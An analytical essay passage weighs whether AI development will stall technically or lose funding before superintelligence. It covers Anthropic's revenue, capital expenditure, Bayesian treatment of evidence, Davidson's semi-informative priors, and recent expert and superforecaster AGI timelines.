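People who think the money will last point mainly to fast-growing revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its operating loss fell from $1.84 for every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 to about four cents in the first half of 2026.

Growth has slowed, however. Revenue rose 144 per cent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but only 47 per cent from the second to the third, as HeadTopics' *Anthropic Raises $81 Billion in Record IPO, Closes First Day at $97.17* pointed out. Growth did not slow further in October, when the annual rate of revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion. That is 14 per cent in a month, which would be about 48 per cent over a quarter at the same pace.

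Anthropic doesn't need to keep growing that fast. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated that the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic before its flotation would make sense if its revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. That would require growth of roughly 50 to 60 per cent a year from its October rate. PitchBook also assumed that Anthropic would keep 40 to 50 per cent of revenue after paying the direct costs of serving customers. If that share fell below 35 per cent, PitchBook's estimate of Anthropic's value would fall by at least 70 per cent. The price investors paid in the flotation implies even more growth than PitchBook calculated.

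Proponents also point to the size of the market. Anthropic estimated that the world's knowledge workers did work worth about $40 trillion in 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. The $1.3 trillion a year needed to repay capital expenditure if it continues at the 2026 level is about 3 per cent of that. AI companies could plausibly earn this much if their systems did a moderate share of the work reliably, but the size of the market is not evidence that they will. If several AI companies compete to do a task, customers will also pay much less for it than they used to pay a person.

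Anthropic's customers could also leave quickly, because many have no long-term contract. Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. I think the growth in revenue is still the proponents' best answer, because it shows that customers outside the AI industry want the product. It makes a collapse of funding in 2027 less likely, but it doesn't show that revenue will catch up with capital expenditure, which is still growing by about 80 per cent a year.

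### Whether rich companies can pay without investors

Another answer is that a few very profitable companies can pay for AI themselves. The five technology companies generated cash at a rate of about $720 billion a year in 2026. If investors stopped lending to them, they could still spend almost as much as they do now, as long as they paid shareholders little or nothing and their advertising, software and cloud sales held up. Google trains its own leading models, so it could continue even if Anthropic and OpenAI ran out of money.

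But the companies couldn't keep increasing their capital expenditure at the recent rate out of their own cash flow, which grew by 29 per cent in a year while capital expenditure doubled. If they had to pay for everything themselves, spending could grow only about as fast as cash flow. In the simple model of the previous section, spending growth of 29 per cent a year would increase the time needed for a thousandfold gain in effective compute from 2.5 years to about four.

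Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet would also have to want to keep spending. They are buying data centres because they expect to profit from them, and part of their cloud revenue comes from AI developers whose own funding might disappear. In a severe downturn, they might keep using their existing data centres but build fewer new ones. This answer is therefore good evidence that frontier training won't end, but weaker evidence that spending won't level off.

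### Whether falling costs will help

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI ability has been falling roughly five- to tenfold a year. If that continues, a research programme that lost 90% of its budget could afford to run today's best systems again within about a year and a half.

However, falling costs can make it harder to raise money for the next generation of systems. If competition pushes prices down tenfold, revenue rises only if customers use more than ten times as much AI. OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that customers used them more as a result, but it hasn't said whether they spent more in total. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a cheaper model, Kimi K3, and AI shares fell because investors feared that the leading companies would have to lower their prices.

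A developer who spends a billion dollars on a new model also has less time to earn it back if rivals can soon match the model for a tenth of the cost. Falling costs therefore do more to preserve existing progress than to secure funding for further progress. The effect on funding may be the more important of the two for a forecast for 2030, but not for one measured in centuries.

### Whether governments would step in

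If private investors left, governments might pay instead, for fear that a rival country would build superintelligence first. Rivalry with Japan increased government funding for AI in the 1980s, and rivalry with the Soviet Union led the United States to pay for the Apollo Moon landings.

Apollo gives a rough idea of how much a frightened government might spend. In 1966, when the programme was near its peak, NASA's budget was about 0.7 per cent of American GDP. The same share today would be more than $200 billion a year. That is about five times what Anthropic was spending on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter, so a government could fund one or two leading developers and still have plenty left for research. But it is less than a third of what the four largest technology companies spent on capital projects in 2026, so it could replace the developers' own spending but not all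 the spending on data centres.

No government has had to make this choice yet, because private investors are still funding AI. The American government may not make it quickly. Voters had just shown that they disliked data centres, and the government was paying the highest long-term interest rates in more than 20 years. State-owned investment funds, such as Qatar's, already own shares in AI companies, but they invest to make a profit and might leave when other investors do. Rivalry would be a stronger motive if one government believed that another was close to superintelligence, but a crash in AI shares would make that harder to believe. State funding is therefore more plausible if private money runs out while progress is still fast than if investors leave because progress has stalled.

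### Chalmers's comparison with energy

The size of the world economy supports Chalmers's remark that money, like energy, should not run short. The four companies' capital expenditure in 2026 was about 0.6 per cent of world output, which was $118 trillion in 2025. Humanity could fund AI development at this level for centuries if it wanted to.

But the comparison with energy is weak in one respect, because people who have money can decide to spend it on something else, while sunlight reaches the Earth whether or not anyone expects to profit from it. A shortage of funding would therefore usually be partly a shortage of motivation, the kind of defeater that Chalmers considers most likely. He could reply that over centuries somebody is likely to want to pay, especially as the cost falls. That is reasonable for his forecast, which allows time for several crashes and recoveries.

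It gives much less support to forecasts that depend on spending continuing to grow. If the four companies' capital expenditure grew by 80 per cent a year, it would reach 5 per cent of world output in about three and a half years and exceed all of it in under nine. The size of the world economy, like the supply of chips, limits how long spending can grow at this rate.

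## What evidence should change the forecast

In November 2026 AI shares fell sharply and Anthropic raised a record sum from investors, so both sides of the argument about funding could claim support from the same month. To judge such evidence, one has to compare how likely it would be if an objection were right with how likely it would be if the objection were wrong. It supports the objection only if the first probability is higher, and the ratio between the two measures how strongly:

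odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the objection is right / probability if it is wrong).

Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that AI funding is about to collapse, and that share prices crash before 90 per cent of collapses but also crash 40 per cent of the time when no collapse follows. A crash is then 2.25 times as likely if a collapse is coming, and should raise your estimate from 20 to 36 per cent. If no crash comes, your estimate should fall to 4 per cent. Anyone who would treat a crash as evidence of a coming collapse therefore has to treat its absence as evidence against one. Evidence that people would see whether or not a claim is true should not change their estimate, which is why selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument.

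### Seventy years without human-level AI

The most familiar evidence that the problem is too hard is that researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and nobody has succeeded. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to work out how much this failure should count. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly updates on how much effort was going into AI and whether anyone had built AGI. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

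Davidson's simplest model treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. A traditional rule for such cases, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, starts with a 50 per cent chance in the first year. That would have made AGI 91 per cent likely within ten years, which is absurd for an ambitious research project, so Davidson starts much lower.

Let the first-year chance be 1/(b + 1), so that b is one less than its reciprocal. If the chance is 1 in 300, b is 299. Each failure makes success in the next year look a little less likely, and in the model the chance falls to 1/(b + 2) in the second year, 1/(b + 3) in the third, and so on. The probability that all of the first n years fail is therefore

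b/(b + 1) × (b + 1)/(b + 2) × … × (b + n − 1)/(b + n) = b/(b + n),

because each denominator cancels the next numerator.

Now suppose you thought in 1956 that there was a 20 per cent chance that AGI was impossible. If it is impossible, failure was certain. If it is possible, the probability of failure was b/(b + n). After n failed years, the probability that it is impossible becomes

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × b/(b + n)).

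For the 70 years since 1956, this gives:

| First-year chance, if AGI is possible | Probability of 70 failed years, if AGI is possible | Probability that AGI is impossible, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 93% | 21% |
| 1 in 300 | 81% | 24% |
| 1 in 100 | 59% | 30% |
| 1 in 20 | 21% | 54% |

The results differ because failure is more surprising when the initial probability of success was higher. At 1 in 300, the model gives an even chance of success within 299 years, so 70 years of failure is roughly what we would expect. At 1 in 20, it gives an even chance within 19 years, so 70 years of failure suggests that something was wrong with the original assumptions.

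Davidson preferred a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure. He based this partly on 11 ambitious technologies that scientists and engineers eventually developed, after a median of 75 years, though he thought all his arguments for the range were fairly weak. He also rejected chances above 1 in 20 because they would imply an implausibly large shift towards impossibility. This is a little circular, since the calculation is meant to determine the size of that shift, but he is open about adjusting his assumptions until both the assumptions and the results seem reasonable.

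A large shift towards believing that AGI is impossible doesn't make it less likely to arrive soon. After 70 failures, someone who started at 1 in 20 gives AGI about a 4.7 per cent chance of arriving in the next ten years, even after allowing for the 54 per cent chance that it is impossible. Someone who started at 1 in 300 gives it only 2 per cent. Davidson concluded that past failure can't justify considering AGI very unlikely in the near future, and that people who hold this view must have thought from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

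Failure also supports "possible but very hard" over "possible and fairly easy". Davidson considered someone who in 1956 gave equal weight to first-year chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. By 2020 that person's weights should have shifted to about 7, 36 and 56 per cent. But 70 years of failure are very likely whether a problem takes a thousand years or can never be solved, so the record so far is little help in telling the two apart.

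### Criticisms of the calculation

A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an illustrated guide to Davidson's method, called the method "useless". The reader doubted that a "first trial" is clearly defined and has a sensible probability, or that it has anything to do with the chance of success in later trials.

Davidson partly answers this. If you choose the first-trial probability to give a fixed chance of success over the first 20 years, such as 10 per cent, it makes almost no difference whether each trial lasts a month or a year. He accepts that a constant chance of success is unrealistic, so he also tried a model in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. After about 50 years, its yearly chances of success were within a factor of about two of those in the simple model. But he assumed that nobody knows how many steps remain. If we know that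 several difficult steps remain, the simple model is too optimistic about the next few years.

The years also probably should not count equally, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956, with far more computation. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4 to 8 per cent when he counted percentage increases in research effort instead of years, and to 15 per cent when he counted increases in computation. He also considered starting the count in 2000, roughly when computation equal to his estimate for the brain became affordable. Starting then leaves 26 failures instead of 70, which lowers the probability of impossibility in the last row of the table from 54 to 37 per cent. People who think early researchers could not have succeeded because their computers were too slow should therefore give those researchers' failure less weight.

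The most serious limitation is that Davidson deliberately left out all evidence about what AI systems can do, how they work and how fast they are improving, along with theorems from computer science and the opinions of AI researchers. His isolated forecaster would learn the same from 2026 as from a year in which AI hadn't improved at all. His overall estimate, which included a 10 per cent chance that AGI is impossible, was an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, falling to 4.6 per cent if it had not arrived by 2025. Davidson meant his results only as a starting point, and they were a reasonable one, but the evidence he left out now matters much more than the evidence he used.

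### A stall would drive investors away

The two main objections are connected. If AI stops improving, investors have less reason to pay for the next generation of systems, so a stall makes a collapse in funding more likely. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a stall, and that funding has an 80 per cent chance of collapsing if AI stalls but only a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. There are four possible outcomes:

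| | Funding collapses | Funding holds up |
|---|---|---|
| **AI stalls** | 24% | 6% |
| **AI keeps improving** | 14% | 56% |

The chance of avoiding both problems is 56 per cent (0.7 × 0.8). Someone who treated them as independent would multiply 0.7 by 0.62, because funding collapses in 38 per cent of cases overall, and get only 43 per cent. This mistake is common, and it can make almost any prediction seem unlikely if the forecaster lists enough obstacles and gives each a moderate probability.

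The connection also has a downside for proponents. A stall and a loss of funding occur together in 24 per cent of cases, compared with about 11 per cent if they were independent. The combination is worse than either problem alone, because researchers would need to find a new method when they had the least money to look for one.

In this example, news that funding had collapsed would raise the probability of a stall from 30 to 63 per cent. That increase would be too large if the collapse had an obvious outside cause, such as a war or a sharp rise in interest rates, because investors would have had a reason to leave even if AI was improving quickly.

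A loss of funding also slows research, so poor results afterwards are weak evidence that the problem is hard. Forecasts can help cause what they predict. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues, the philosopher Marco Grossi (2025) uses the word "reflexivity" for cases in which people's assessment of a risk changes the risk itself. He was writing about accidents and bans, but the same could happen with funding. If enough investors expect a stall and withdraw their money, progress will slow, and they may conclude that they were right about the technology.

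### Evidence for each objection

The table rates several kinds of evidence that people cite, or might cite, in support of the two objections.

| Evidence | The problem is too hard | The money is running out |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that nobody can feasibly learn human-level abilities from the data developers have | Strong | Weak until investors react |
| Several years of flat results while computation and research effort keep growing | Strong against present methods, weak against all methods | Moderate |
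| Falling budgets for frontier training at most leading developers | Weak | Strong |
| A crash in AI share prices | Almost none | Weak |
| A missed date | Depends on how confident the forecast was | Weak |
| A benchmark on which scores have stopped rising near 100 per cent | None | None |

**An impossibility proof** would be the strongest evidence, because a sound proof cannot have a false conclusion. The remaining doubt would be whether the proof is sound and addresses the right problem. The Ingenia theorem does not address the right problem. It applies to arbitrary data and would be true whether or not human behaviour is learnable, so it gives no reason to prefer either view.

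Flat results are strong evidence that present methods have stalled only if the inputs kept growing. Suppose you think there is a 30 per cent chance of a stall. If a flat year has a 60 per cent chance of occurring during a stall and a 10 per cent chance otherwise, one such year should raise your estimate to 72 per cent. A second flat year would add less if both resulted from the same temporary problem, such as a delay in delivering new chips. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose by about 25 points between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-6 Astra. If it rose by only a few points over the next two years while several companies used many times more computation, it would be hard to deny that present methods had stalled.

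**A missed date** counts most against people who were sure of it. Suppose two forecasters both start with the same 30 per cent chance that methods stall, and both believe a stall would rule out AGI by 2030. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, a forecaster who was 90 per cent sure it would arrive without a stall should raise the chance of a stall to 81 per cent. One who thought it only 20 per cent likely without a stall should raise the chance to just 35 per cent. Companies' announcements deserve less weight than either forecast. Most of the promises in the study of 914 AI companies went unkept, so a missed promise is normal even for technology that eventually works.

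A flat score on a saturated benchmark doesn't show that progress has stalled, because a score near 100 per cent can barely rise. Reaching that score is still evidence against earlier claims that machines could not do the task, as happened with FrontierMath.

**Falling training budgets** would be close to the loss of funding that people predict, but the reason for the fall would still need checking. OpenAI paused training in 2026 over safety, not money, and a company might also spend less because better algorithms had made training cheaper. Neither reason would easily explain a fall that lasted more than a year and affected Google as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. The failure of a large cloud firm, or a developer's attempt to get out of its computing contracts, would be weaker evidence than falling budgets but stronger than a fall in share prices.

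Even if we were certain that AI would lose its funding, that would be weak evidence that superintelligence will *never* arrive. In one of Grossi's scenarios, an accident turns people against AI and it loses its funding, but powerful AI still arrives, more slowly and mostly by improving itself. AI research has also recovered from every earlier loss of funding.

A voluntary pause is weak evidence for a lasting ban, since companies would pause after an accident whether or not a ban was coming. An international agreement to monitor AI chips would be much stronger evidence, especially if it survived several changes of government.

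### Evidence against each objection

The best evidence against a stall would be an AI system that could reliably do a demanding job for months, for less than a person costs, in a company that had not helped build it. Many critics say present methods cannot produce such a system, so one would be very unlikely to appear if they were right. A new benchmark record is weaker evidence, because developers can train systems for a particular test.

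Faster progress without more computation or human researchers would be evidence against the objection from diminishing returns. METR's study of Anthropic is weaker evidence because the company's inputs were growing too. A validated emulation of a whole worm or fly would support a different part of the case by showing that researchers can find the biological details that wiring maps leave out, but it would add little support to forecasts of superintelligence within ten years.

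Japan's Fifth Generation project showed that high spending is not evidence that the problem is solvable. Record fundraising is also weak evidence that the money will last, because investors pay record sums shortly before a boom ends, too. Stronger evidence would be several years in which customers outside the AI industry paid enough to cover training, staff and the full cost of the data centres. It would be stronger still if developers kept increasing their computation through a severe crash. The leading developers did so in the autumn of 2026, but this was only a partial test because the crash was short and they had signed many of their contracts beforehand.

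### What forecasters expect

People can agree on a measurement and still disagree about what it implies. To find out where they disagree, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight experts and ten "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. They asked what each person would predict about the speed of AI progress and its effects on society if certain results came in. Most published forecasts give only a date. Asking for conditional predictions is a good way to find out which evidence would change people's minds, because they have to commit to an answer before they see the evidence.

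The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a larger survey from April and May 2026. Its demanding definition of AGI requires a system on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the person. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, but expected it by 2047.

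The experts gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2050 only on the condition that it arrives before 2100, which they thought 80 per cent likely. News reports could easily drop that condition and write "experts expect AGI by 2050". Multiplying the two probabilities gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, and the overall chance doesn't pass 50 per cent until the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same people.) The other 20 per cent covers every obstacle, from impossibility to a ban, as well as the chance that AGI exists but the panel can't agree that it does.

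The forecasters in the same survey seem to have been too cautious about the near future. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI systems would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for one of Anthropic's models. This is a reason to be more sceptical of the experts' later dates, though a system that does well on software tasks may still be far from the institute's definition of AGI.

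Forecasters had already revised their views slightly. In 2025, the institute had asked them to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Nine months later, the experts who answered both times had raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89.

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, gave much earlier dates. On 26 July 2026, it listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The earlier date is for a system that can pass a few set tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The later one also requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car. The 2032 and 2050 dates therefore differ partly because people disagreed and partly because they were predicting different things.

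The AI Futures Project mainly forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR had published improved measurements. In August the project added a method based on how much faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

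Kokotajlo thought that AI was providing a twofold speed-up, that the excess of this multiple over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and so points to the spring of 2028. If the speed-up in August had been only 4 per cent, which he treated as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the date would be the spring of 2030. If it had been twofold but the doubling time had lengthened to ten months, the date would be early 2030. With this forecast, unlike most, readers therefore know which measurements to watch, namely the speed-up and its doubling time.

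The group's August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out bans and deliberate slowdowns. Under Brendan Halstead's assumptions, the group's model gave a 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. Halstead lowered these to 60 and 80 per cent because he thought the model was too confident. The group's November forecast of AI able to replace human researchers in 2027 also assumes the fastest technically feasible development.

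New evidence will not always make forecasts of superintelligence more precise. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project thought that another year of data should, on average, reduce the uncertainty. But uncertainty might grow if the data pointed to a later date, because computation and staff would probably be growing more slowly by then and the possible dates would be spread over more years.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by five groups of experts, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years but that none seemed especially reliable. Because the groups were reacting to many of the same results, their shared shift should count as one piece of evidence rather than five. None of the milestones they forecast is superintelligence, so someone who accepts the forecasts still needs an argument that progress will continue that far.

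### Obstacles that nobody has listed

Cappelen and colleagues combine the probabilities of separate obstacles into one. They estimate the chance of a technical plateau, then the chance of a ban if there is no plateau. This accounts for any dependence between the two, as the 56 per cent calculation above did for a stall and a loss of funding. To show how widely the results can vary, they invent several characters with different opinions. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

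| Character | Technical plateau | Ban, if there is no technical plateau | Extremely powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 67% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 81% |

The characters are named for their views on whether humanity will survive AI, so an "optimist" here expects obstacles to stop superintelligence from arriving. Their numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts, and cover a few thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues reject only the strong optimist's view as unreasonable. The remaining estimates range from 25 to 81 per cent, so the method clarifies disagreements but doesn't settle them.

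Grossi objects that dependence can matter even when people know nothing about an obstacle. Cappelen and colleagues' full calculation includes two further safeguards, harmless goals ("alignment") and human oversight. Giving each of the four safeguards a 50 per cent chance of working if the earlier ones fail makes the chance of catastrophe 6.25 per cent. But some methods of oversight would rely on aligned AI, and would be useless if alignment had failed. If half of the methods are like this, Grossi argues, oversight has only a 25 per cent chance of working, and the chance of catastrophe rises to about 9.4 per cent. Similarly, forecasters estimating whether governments would replace private investors have to assume that the investors have already left, and ask why they did.

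His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that any list of obstacles may be incomplete, and nobody can say how probable the missing ones are. The 56 per cent chance of avoiding both a stall and a funding collapse falls to 28 per cent if we allow for one unknown obstacle with a 50 per cent chance of occurring, and to 3.5 per cent if we allow for four. We have no evidence about whether to allow for one or four. Grossi therefore thinks that such estimates make sense only when the forecaster states an assumption about what the list leaves out.

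Cappelen and colleagues did not answer Grossi, but they used an analogy to defend their list against Leonard Dung's similar objection. Suppose you estimate whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. You might have missed something, but probably not much, because you know why people miss parties. The analogy is flawed because nobody has similar experience of superintelligence being built. Grossi mentions that Bell Laboratories at first declined to apply for a patent on the laser because it saw no use for lasers in telephones.

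Davidson counts failed years regardless of their cause, so his result reflects even an obstacle that nobody has thought of, if it has already been holding research back. But his method cannot detect an obstacle that begins only later, such as a limit on machine ability just above human level.
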